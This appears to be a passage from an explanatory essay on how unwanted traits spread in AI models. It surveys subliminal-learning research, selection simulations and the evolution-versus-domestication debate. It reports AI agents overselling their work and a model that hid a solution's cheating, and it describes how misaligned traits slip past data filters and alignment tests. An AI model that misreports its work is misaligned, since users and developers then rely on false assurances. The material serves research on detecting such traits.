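Overselling is a borderline case of a harmless-looking trait. When an agent describes a half-finished conversion as an "additive approach", the user may lose an afternoon, but nothing in the report would trigger a screen for dangerous content. If an agent oversells a security audit, though, it can leave a company with a vulnerability that the company believes has been ruled out.

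The damage also grows as people depend on more reports. If one report in 20 hides a serious gap, a project that relies on ten independent reports has a 40% chance of containing at least one such gap. Errors can spread from one agent to the next. Greenblatt once had a model merge several solutions to a problem and describe how they differed. One solution had scored high by blatantly cheating. The model knew this but didn't point it out clearly, and Greenblatt wasted time having it merge and tune the result.

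Greenblatt worries most about safety research, where results are hard to judge and developers may soon depend on AIs for much of the work. An AI that oversells its safety research could persuade developers that the next model is safe when neither they nor the AI has shown that it is. He thinks overselling currently does only modestly more damage to safety research than to work on making AI more capable, but he expects the difference to grow if developers fix the problem mainly where customers notice it.

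## Preferences passed on through filtered training data

A trait can pass from one model to another through text that never shows it. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, described this effect, and *Nature* published a later version of the paper in April 2026. Such a trait can't be found by searching the training data for particular words, as a developer could do for a habit like OpenAI's goblin metaphors, or by comparing a model's report with the record of its work, as a user could do with a coding agent suspected of overselling.

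Cloud and colleagues found that a model can learn a trait from responses that don't show it. The earlier toy model leaves out this possibility, so in it a filter that rejects every response with the trait eliminates the trait in one round.

### Owls in lists of numbers

The experiment uses two copies of the same model. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, it has four steps:

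1. Researchers give one copy, the teacher, a system prompt such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Researchers fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the surviving lists without the system prompt, and then ask it about its favourite animal.

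The animal in Cloud and colleagues' main example was the owl. Their filter removed 23–38% of the lists, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Students reliably acquired the teacher's preference when both were OpenAI's GPT-4o or models from its GPT-4.1 family. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the effect appeared for only a few animals. Nief and colleagues later produced it for more animals. In one of their configurations, the original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and the student in 50.4%.

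Training on thousands of number lists might change a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher. Cloud and colleagues therefore also trained control students on lists generated by the original model, which had no added preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used the same control in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Their control students lost about as much general language ability as the others but did not acquire the preference.

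Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers across the teacher's responses, which kept the full set of numbers but destroyed their order. Transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply, so the signal was not simply a few special numbers. They then searched the data for the preference, for instance by asking other language models to judge the data. None of these methods found it, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026).

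Harmful traits can pass through the same filter as a harmless preference for owls. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026) of the journal version, students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful outputs, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a habit with no obvious meaning, a tendency to pick a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions, also transferred in seven of eight models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

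### The argument from shared weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*: one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified version of the reasoning goes like this:

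1. A small training step towards liking owls changes the teacher's weights by *d*.
2. The same weights produce all of the model's outputs, so the change also slightly alters the numbers it writes. For a small change, the alteration is about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how sensitive each output is to each weight.
3. The student learns to imitate the altered numbers. The step that reduces its error fastest is proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jd*.
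4. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is then proportional to *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|², which is a square and cannot be negative.

The student therefore changes at least partly in the same direction as the teacher did, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the numbers. Since that change increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's preference for them increases too.

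In a simple example, a network has two weights, *u* and *v*, which both start at 0. The network's liking for owls equals *u*, and the number it writes equals *u* + *v*. Training the teacher to like owls sets *u* to 1, so the teacher writes 1 instead of 0. The student also starts with both weights at 0, and training it to write 1 raises them equally until each reaches 0.5. It ends up with half of the teacher's liking for owls, although its training data contained only a number. A shared starting point helps because the same data can affect a different network differently. If the number equaled *v* − *u* in the student, the data would push *u* down to −0.5 and make the student dislike owls.

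The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't predict how large the effect will be. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the main experiment the teacher had the same weights as the student, plus a system prompt. The student in that experiment saw only the numbers the teacher wrote. Schrodi and colleagues point out in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that transfer is expected when the student sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), but is harder to explain when the student sees only sampled text, such as these numbers.

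In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how a student picks up a preference that a system prompt gave its teacher. A model's activations are the numbers its network computes as it processes text, and a steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to them to change the model's behaviour. A system prompt telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activations in much the same way as adding a steering vector. The vector makes the teacher more likely to mention cats in answers about animals, and it also has arbitrary side effects on the numbers the teacher generates. A student that learns to reproduce these side effects acquires a similar vector, and with it the liking for cats.

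Two experiments support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, almost nothing transferred. They also tested 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B. For four of them, including frogs and giraffes, adding the vector directly did not change the model's stated preference, and none of those preferences transferred.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the links between animals and numbers are arbitrary. A cat-loving model might, for example, write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If such links carried the preference, adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights should have weakened the transfer. Instead, it made transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The results disagree with Blank and colleagues on one point, because in Hadley and Gultepe's experiments,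 students of prompted teachers showed no sign of having learned a steering vector. But Hadley and Gultepe derived their vectors from questions about animals rather than from the teacher's prompt, so they may have looked for the wrong vector.

### Ten generations of students

These experiments stop after one student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Ryan Vo and colleagues continued the chain for ten generations, using Qwen2.5-7B throughout.

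Each original teacher was a copy of the model fine-tuned on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer mentioned owls. The teacher then wrote 30,000 continuations of number lists, and a filter kept those containing only digits, spaces and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining continuations, then wrote its own as the next teacher. This process repeated, so only the original teachers trained on text about owls.

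To measure the trait, Vo and colleagues asked each model 20 questions that invited it to choose an animal, three times each, and counted the answers containing "owl". The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the three teachers mentioned them every time. Across the three lineages, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth.

The largest drop came at the first step, when the training data changed from owl text to numbers. The decline then slowed, with each student keeping on average 86% of its predecessor's rate between generations one and five, and 93% between generations five and ten. All three lineages declined, to between 18% and 25%, whereas drift would have scattered them, so imitation itself probably weakens the preference slightly each time. Ten generations are too few to show whether the rate would reach zero or level off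 above it.

The filter affected transfer by reducing the amount of training data. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls in every test answer, yet the share of their lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Only 444 lists passed from the teacher with the lowest share, and its students did not acquire the preference. When Vo and colleagues cut the data to the same size for a teacher whose preference had transferred, owl mentions in its students fell from 36.7% to 3.9%, close to the original model's 2.5% on that set of questions. A developer who saw a trait disappear after filtering could easily conclude that the filter had removed the signal, when the student had been trained on too few examples.

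### Present inside the model but not in its answers

Vo and colleagues also measured the trait inside the models, with what they call an activation probe:

1. They gave each owl teacher and the original model 20 prompts about choosing an animal and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt. The average difference between teacher and original gave one direction per teacher.
2. To judge a lineage, they combined the directions from the other two lineages' teachers, so that no part of the yardstick came from the lineage under test.
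3. They then measured how far each student's activations had moved from the original model's along that direction, using the same 20 questions as in the owl count.

At one layer near the end of the network, the first students scored about 75% of their teachers' value, and the tenth generation scored 57.5%. This internal change faded much more slowly than the owl mentions did. If the trend continued, the remaining score would fall by only about 7% each time the lineage doubled in length, though ten generations are weak evidence for a forecast about the hundredth.

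All the students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model as a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. When the researchers removed the prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the probe remained positive on every question, at about 30% of its value with the prompt. When they replaced it with one that introduced the model as ChatGPT, owls appeared in 3 of 180 answers.

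Without the prompt, the original teachers still mentioned owls in 75–87% of their answers, so the word count could detect them. The students had probably learned the preference as part of how they respond to the default prompt. Nief and colleagues found the same dependence in a student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the default prompt but only 12.9% without it. In students that had learned to prefer cats or eagles, most of the effect returned when the researchers switched on the learned changes only while the model processed the word "Qwen".

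A positive probe score doesn't prove that the remaining change is about owls, because the tenth-generation students also scored positive on a decoy direction that Vo and colleagues had built by comparing two sets of questions about dolphins. So the researchers ran a steering test, in which they took the average difference between a tenth-generation student's activations and the original model's, measured with the default prompt, and added it to the original model's activations while it wrote. At the strongest setting they report, the original model mentioned owls in 21.1% of its answers with the default prompt and 18.9% without any. Differences from a lineage that had no owl teacher, and from the lineage with only 444 lists, produced no mentions of owls.

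The steering test shows that the students' internal change can produce mentions of owls even without a system prompt. This suggests that the students didn't mention owls without one because the change inside them is weaker then, not because the missing prompt prevents a model from mentioning them. The test doesn't show that a student would ever do so without the added vector. That vector was almost as large as the activations it modified, and the researchers had measured it under the prompt that brings out the preference.

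The percentages come from tests of one harmless preference in one small model, and every student started from the original weights. In a real lineage, each model might start from the previous model's weights, which could weaken or strengthen the trait. Vo and colleagues chose the seeds for two of the three lineages because most of the lists those seeds produced passed the filter, so a typical teacher may transmit less of the preference. The students also trained with low-rank adapters, and researchers disagree about whether the effect depends on them.

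### The dispute over low-rank training

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,000 × 4,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers. LoRA builds the change by multiplying a 4,000 × *r* table by an *r* × 4,000 table, where *r* is the rank. At rank 8, it trains 64,000 numbers.

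Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer rose and then fell as they increased the rank. Cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64, while full fine-tuning transferred neither. They think a student could learn only which digits the teacher favours, but at some ranks it learns a different solution that links the digits to the animal. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training, and reported that it needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately.

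Tang and colleagues found exceptions to both conditions. They used Pythia-160M, which has about one-fortieth as many weights as Qwen2.5-7B, and trained each student for 20 passes through 10,000 lists. Under full fine-tuning, a preference transferred with plain gradient descent, which does not scale each weight's step. With LoRA, plain gradient descent worked at least as well as AdamW, a common variant of Adam, once they raised the learning rate several hundredfold.

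| Study | Main student models | Source of the teacher's preference | Result of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | System prompt | No transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B | System prompt | No transfer |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Fine-tuning | No transfer with AdamW, some with plain gradient descent |
| Vo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | Not tested |

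The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Tang and colleagues transferred preferences without low-rank adapters, which is enough to show that the adapters are not strictly necessary. But the students that acquired a preference in these tests became 1 to 4 nats worse at predicting ordinary text, meaning that the probability they gave the correct next token was, on average, about 2.7 to 55 times lower. No developer would release a model with that much damage. With AdamW, full fine-tuning on 10,000 lists transferred nothing at any of eight learning rates, which agrees with the earlier papers.

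The amount of data may matter more than the adapters. Tang and colleagues cite a later experiment that found transfer at every adapter rank, given a suitable learning rate and enough examples. Full fine-tuning also produced transfer, but only with far more than 10,000 examples. Calling the effect an artefact therefore seems too strong, though it is fair to call it fragile in small experiments. Large developers train on far more data, so they can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent transfer. The strongest early results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI has not published.

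### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need the same initial weights. They compared versions of Pythia-160M that differed in initial weights, pretraining data order, or both. Some published versions that supposedly had different initial weights turned out to share them, so the researchers trained new ones. They counted how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

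| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer also happens without shared weights, but it is usually much weaker. It occurred between Pythia and OLMo, model families with different architectures, where 14% of students beat every control. This is consistent with Cloud and colleagues' theorem that shared weights are enough to push a student towards its teacher, since the theorem doesn't rule out other routes.

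Developers often create conditions that help preferences pass through filtered data. In rejection sampling, for instance, a model trains on its own best responses. A company that trains its model on a competitor's outputs is probably less exposed to this effect, at least when it uses only the text.

Some forms of distillation train the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, not just on text. Tang and colleagues did this with ordinary passages written by the students, and a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. They had excluded passages that mentioned animals, but the teacher's probabilities still covered animal names. In a version limited to the teacher's ten most likely tokens, ignoring 43 animal-name tokens greatly reduced transfer. Filtering only the passages would not stop a preference from being passed on through the probabilities.

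### Testing for a trait that the data does not show

A developer can't clear a dataset of this kind by reading it, so a review also needs to record which model wrote the data and whether that model shares weights with the student. If the teacher has a known quirk, the developer can test the student for it with the system prompt used in training and with several others. Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students would have passed a test without a system prompt but failed a test with the default one.

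Even a test for the right quirk can be too narrow. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teacher models preferences for particular colours, animals, cities and other things, then measured how the student models' probabilities changed for 30 options of the same kind. In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, at least one other option gained more, relative to its starting probability, than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

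Egan and colleagues propose looking for an unknown trait in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. They have the suspect teacher write data for several unrelated tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each dataset, and look for a weight change that is similar in every copy. Useful skills should vary from task to task, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear in each copy to about the same extent.

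Suppose three datasets change a model's coding ability by 2, 5 and 8 units and its liking for owls by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The average coding change is five times as large, but the owl change is more consistent, so dividing each average by the variance of the changes gives about 0.8 for coding and 150 for owls. Researchers can then amplify the owl change until the model mentions owls in unrelated conversations, which reveals the trait, or subtract the change to remove it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method recovered animal preferences without needing them specified in advance, and removing them barely affected the model's performance on the tasks.

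The method needs access to the weights and enough varied data from the teacher, and it can miss a trait that transfers unevenly or that the tasks require. It always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so someone still has to amplify that direction, read what the model writes, and decide whether the result is a trait or just a skill that all the tasks shared.

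## Two simulations: correlated traits and imperfect tests

The owl preference passed from one model to another because the same weights produce both number lists and answers about animals. Links between traits also matter when developers select for a trait they measure, because linked traits they don't measure can change with it. A market simulation published in October 2026 shows this. Another simulation, from April 2026, deals with a related problem, in which some harmful things score well on the test itself.

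### A market that charged for tokens

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up a population of 20 agents that all ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, which combined two products of five-digit numbers.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free. In the token market, each token an agent wrote cost 1 unit and wrong answers were free. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed the agent. They then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite that agent's system prompt "with variation", and gave the rewritten prompt to a new agent.

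Nobody told the agents how the market paid or whether their answers were right, and they remembered nothing between rounds, so they couldn't work out what would earn more. Only the mix of prompts in the population could adapt.

At first, agents lost about the same amount in both markets. An agent that was right 37% of the time lost an average of 215 units a round in the accuracy market, and an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 in the token market. To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market, or write no more than 100 tokens in the token market.

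The researchers ran each market ten times, along with a condition that had no selection. The averages were:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The token market didn't charge agents for accuracy, but their accuracy collapsed anyway. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps. The researchers had switched off Claude's separate reasoning mode, so the agents could only do this in text that they paid for. Agents whose prompts encouraged careful working went bankrupt, and the survivors' prompts had lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

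Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was about as strong within each market and in the condition without selection, so selection did not create it. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the correlation to the model itself.

The token market is an extreme example of one trait affecting a score only through another, as with the jokes and crude remarks earlier. Accurate agents went bankrupt sooner because they wrote more. Giving a wrong answer would not in itself have saved them money.

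Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they knew that accuracy and token use were linked there. The experiment therefore shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is. The market also had no customers, who might have noticed that nine in ten answers were wrong.

### Separating selection from rewriting

In the condition without selection, agents had no balances and could not go bankrupt. The researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. This turnover rate matched or exceeded the average in the two markets.

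Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the study's 12 tests (p = 0.117), but there were only ten runs, so it may still be real. When Claude rewrites a short prompt, it may tend to add instructions to be careful or to show the working. Unlike drift, that bias would raise accuracy consistently across runs.

If the bias is real, it could account for about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. In the token market, selection would have had to overcome the bias, since accuracy there ended 57 points below the condition without selection. Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from that condition. Token use differed significantly only in the token market, where it fell, so the rise from 312 to 443 in the accuracy market might not be due to selection at all.

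Selection also reduced the variety of prompts. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. Without selection, this never happened, and an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived. Any other trait of the winning founder's prompt, such as an oddly formal tone, could have spread along with its brevity, even if that trait had no effect on cost. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. Pilgrim and colleagues did not track such traits, and later rewriting could have removed them, but hitchhiking is a plausible way for a harmless quirk to become universal.

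### The equation for correlated traits

Biologists have an equation for the side effects of selection. Russell Lande published it in 1979, and in 1983 he and Stevan Arnold showed how to measure selection on several traits at once. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, notes that Lande took his statistical tools from plant and animal breeding. The equation is

Δz̄ = Gβ

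- z̄ is the list of average trait values in a population, and Δz̄ is how much they change in one generation.
- G is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal holds the variance of each trait, and the other entries hold covariances, which are positive when two traits tend to rise and fall together.
- β is the list of selection gradients. Each one is the change in relative fitness (reproductive success compared with the average) when one trait increases by a unit and the other traits stay the same. It has nothing to do with the training strength *β* in the earlier formula for sycophancy.

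Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, derives the equation in three steps:

1. Selection shifts the trait averages among the survivors by *s*, the covariance between each trait and relative fitness.
2. This shift mixes selection on a trait itself with selection on the traits correlated with it. Multiplying *s* by P⁻¹, where P is the table of all variation, heritable or not, separates the two and gives β.
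3. Offspring inherit only part of the shift. If inheritance is linear, that part is GP⁻¹*s*, which equals Gβ.

With two traits, the equation becomes

change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

change in trait 2 = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose developers want an assistant's answers to be thorough but not padded. Thoroughness and padding each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The selection gradient is +0.5 for thoroughness and −0.2 for padding. Thoroughness then changes by 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. Padding changes by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it increases even though selection acts against it.

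| Selection on padding | Change in thoroughness | Change in padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| −0.2 | +0.34 | +0.20 |
| −0.4 | +0.18 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

If developers consider padding harmless and don't penalise it, it increases by 0.4. They would need a penalty of 0.4 just to stop this increase, and thoroughness would then improve only about a third as fast as without one. Few developers would accept that slowdown to control a trait they regard as harmless.

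If the unwanted trait carries a penalty, the correlation may only delay its decline. Svensson explains that a population with correlated traits tends to approach the best combination along a curved path and might still reach it eventually. Once answers are thorough enough, selection for thoroughness weakens and the penalty can start to reduce the padding, but without a penalty, nothing reduces it.

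Holsinger describes a real example from Lande and Arnold's work, in which researchers collected 94 bugs after a storm on Lake Michigan, 39 of them alive. Other things being equal, a larger thorax improved a bug's chance of survival. But the survivors' thoraxes were slightly smaller on average, because bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings, and selection against large wings was stronger.

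Correlations well below 0.8 can also matter. In garter snakes, the genetic correlation between the number of vertebrae in the body and in the tail was about 0.3. Arnold calculated that 49% of the difference in tail vertebrae between coastal and inland populations was a side effect of selection on body vertebrae.

### Where the equation fits AI training poorly

G describes differences among the members of a population, but most AI training adjusts a single network. Let *J* be a table of how sensitive each trait is to each of the network's weights. A small step of plain gradient training changes the weights in proportion to *J*ᵀβ, which changes the traits in proportion to *JJ*ᵀβ, so *JJ*ᵀ takes the place of G. Two traits therefore change together when the same weights affect both in the same direction, even if the traits aren't correlated across different models.

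Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues more broadly that natural selection and most training algorithms share a mathematical form. Each step multiplies a push towards better performance by a matrix that rescales it. In a population, this is the covariance matrix, while other algorithms use other matrices. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, argues that ordinary stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates evolution with the right kind of noise added, while Adam also needs a change to its momentum term.

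Frank derives the shared form by rearranging the definition of change, so the equation holds whatever happens and doesn't predict outcomes on its own. To predict a side effect in a particular network, a developer would have to measure how the network's traits depend on its weights.

Those measurements would also go out of date. Holsinger warns that using the equation over many generations assumes that G stays constant, but every training update changes the network, and developers also change the data and rewards. The equation more closely fits evolution strategies, which try random variations of a network's weights and move the average towards the better ones. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) reports that researchers have used the equation to predict the progress of evolutionary algorithms. But it also notes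 that when the spread of the variations changes, so does the objective that the algorithm climbs.

The equation also relies on a normal distribution of genotypes (a bell curve), according to *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*. Padding might roughly follow a bell curve, but a habit that appears in one answer in 1,000 does not.

A more serious limitation for harmless-looking traits is that the equation covers only measured traits, as Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out. Developers are least likely to measure traits they think are harmless. If they measure thoroughness and padding but not flattery, and users reward flattery, the analysis may attribute flattery's effect to whichever measured trait is correlated with it.

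The equation also leaves out changes that occur during copying. The more general Price equation, which Frank uses, adds a term for them:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *w* is relative fitness, and Δ*z* is the difference between a parent and its copy. The first term is selection. The second is the average change during copying, and the market experiment's no-selection condition was a way to estimate it. In AI development the second term may often be larger, because developers deliberately change each new model.

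### Beliefs that look good and do harm

The score in the token market accurately measured the wrong thing. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studies a test that is meant to measure the right thing but is only partly accurate.

Each model in this simulation is a set of "beliefs", each with a test signal (how good it looks on an alignment test) and a true value (how much good or harm it does in the world). The correlation between the two, *ρ*, measures how good the test is. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it has a positive signal and a negative value, although the simulation doesn't model any intent to deceive.

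In the basic version, both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero. The share of beliefs that look good but do harm is then

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/(2π)

A little geometry explains the formula:

1. Draw two independent numbers, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂, from the same bell curve. Let the true value be *Z*₁ and the test signal be *ρZ*₁ + √(1 − *ρ*²)*Z*₂, which gives the two a correlation of *ρ*.
2. Plot *Z*₁ across and *Z*₂ upwards. All directions from the centre are equally likely, so the share of beliefs in any wedge is its angle divided by 360°.
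3. If *ρ* is 0, harmful beliefs lie to the left of the centre and good-looking ones lie above it. The beliefs that are both fill the upper-left quarter, a wedge of 90°.
4. As *ρ* rises, the line between good-looking and bad-looking beliefs turns by an angle of arcsin(*ρ*), and the wedge shrinks by the same angle.

At *ρ* = 0.8 the line has turned by about 53°, which leaves a wedge of 37° containing about 10% of all beliefs. Half of all beliefs look good, so if a developer keeps only those, about 20% of the beliefs they keep fall in the wedge.

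| Correlation *ρ* | Share of all beliefs that look good but do harm | Share of good-looking beliefs that do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

These are the shares before selection. Eicher then let models reproduce according to their average test signal, with each child an exact copy of its parent, and ran every setting 50 times. With a useless test (*ρ* = 0), the deceptive share rose from 25% to an average of 34.7%, because selection favoured good-looking beliefs and half of those were harmful. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained.

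### Stronger selection on the same test

Giving a flawed test's scores more weight made almost no difference in the basic simulation. The final deceptive share was between 19.0% and 21.4% at every strength of selection that Eicher tried. Stronger selection only made the population settle sooner. The simulation had no mutation, so the models could only copy existing sets of beliefs, and much the same sets prevailed in the end.

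A later version draws beliefs from three clusters: one beneficial, one nearly neutral and one deceptive. The beneficial and deceptive clusters have the same average signal, so giving the test more weight can't separate them. When the deceptive cluster made up only 10% of the available beliefs, 31.8% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Some of these probably came from the neutral cluster, since its beliefs can also have a positive signal and a slightly negative value.

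Eicher next added mutation, which swaps some of a child's beliefs for random new ones. This gave selection more variation to act on, and at the strongest setting the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, which would have looked like great progress to a developer who saw only the test. The true value did not improve. With mutation, it was −0.058 under the weakest selection and −0.083 under the strongest.

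Changing the test had mixed results. In one scenario, the evaluator kept replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs. On its own, this change lowered the average true value by 0.060. In another, the evaluator gradually became better at telling good beliefs from bad (*ρ* rose). This cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores, and the gain in true value was not quite significant.

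The best results came from combining mutation, changing questions and an improving evaluator. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 points and the true value rose by 0.122, with no significant loss in test scores. Eicher attributes this to synergy, with each measure making up for the limits of the others. This is plausible, because mutation supplies new beliefs and a better evaluator can select the good ones. But the study did not test the measures in pairs, so the changing questions may have contributed little.

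### Test strength and test coverage

A test's strength is how much its result affects which models or responses survive. Its coverage is how much of a model's behaviour it can detect. Suppose there are ten equally common unwanted traits, and a test can detect six. If developers remove 90% of the cases it can detect, 46% of all cases remain. Raising the removal rate to 99% still leaves about 41%. Extending the test to nine traits while keeping the removal rate at 90% leaves only 19%.

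Wider coverage helps only if the test also correctly scores the traits it detects. In Eicher's simulation, a deceptive belief usually scores well on a question that reaches it, because the score depends on the belief's signal. Changing the coverage in one scenario did not significantly change test scores, and adding questions had very weak effects. OpenAI's first count of goblin mentions likewise detected the habit but had no apparent effect on training.

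Neither simulation trained a language model. The market experiment changed only Claude's prompts, not its weights. Eicher's models contain no language, and their beliefs interact only through the test. Developers therefore can't learn from these studies which traits are correlated inside a real network, how high *ρ* is for a real release test, or how quickly a side effect would appear in training. The studies do show that selection can produce these results even when no model plans anything.

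### Equal scores, different models

Earlier work on real trained models had found that models with equal test scores can differ greatly. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples the model has not seen from the same source as the training data. Similarly, the equation *x* + *y* = 10 doesn't determine whether *x* is 3 or 8.

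D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The resulting models scored about the same on held-out data but differed on stress tests. These tests use specially chosen inputs to check particular behaviour, such as whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. The researchers found these differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

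Underspecification differs from a fault that the training data rewards. An underspecified training process produces some copies with a fault and others without it. By contrast, one system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did predict cancer in the training data, so training would have rewarded every copy for using it.

Developers can apply the same distinction when they repeat a training run to see whether a harmless-looking trait returns, as in the bird-name example. If only some copies have the trait, training didn't determine whether a model would have it. Copies that share a base model may all inherit the trait from it, so the repeated runs have to start early enough to rule this out. Repeating the whole process is expensive for a large model. The models in the 2020 study were far smaller than today's and mostly made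 narrow predictions, but the argument doesn't depend on size.

### Natural selection or domestication

Some researchers doubt that evolution is a good guide to AI at all. Much of the dispute goes back to a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, which argued that competition between companies will make AIs selfish and power-seeking. AI systems vary, their features carry over to later systems, and some spread more than others. In biology, those three conditions are enough for natural selection.

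In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the conditions but think it looks more like domestication. People decide which systems to build, copy and withdraw, much as breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Breeders wanted meek, obedient dogs and have produced many. On their view, selfishness typically results from blind selection, so there is little reason to expect it while people control which systems are reproduced.

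In a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels called this reassurance false. Breeders mostly chose traits such as fur colour or milk taste, which don't affect whether people can control the animal, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence. Many people also copy and modify openly available models, and a platform may select for engagement after the developer has selected for obedience.

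In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess computers have become much stronger without becoming harder to control. He argues that dogs and crops had thousands of independent breeders too, and that a company that makes an AI addictive is still choosing the AI's traits for human reasons. He adds that laboratories retrain AIs that appear to deceive people, so deception puts an AI at a disadvantage.

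That last argument works only for behaviour that developers notice and dislike. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that even controlled breeding can go wrong. They argue that people can judge complex AIs only by their outward behaviour, which limits how well tests can rule out rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing genetics.

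In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between controlled breeding and open evolution useful but think regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. A threshold for uncontrolled replication would matter a great deal to the dispute over selfish AI but less for harmless-looking traits, which can spread while people are fully in control.

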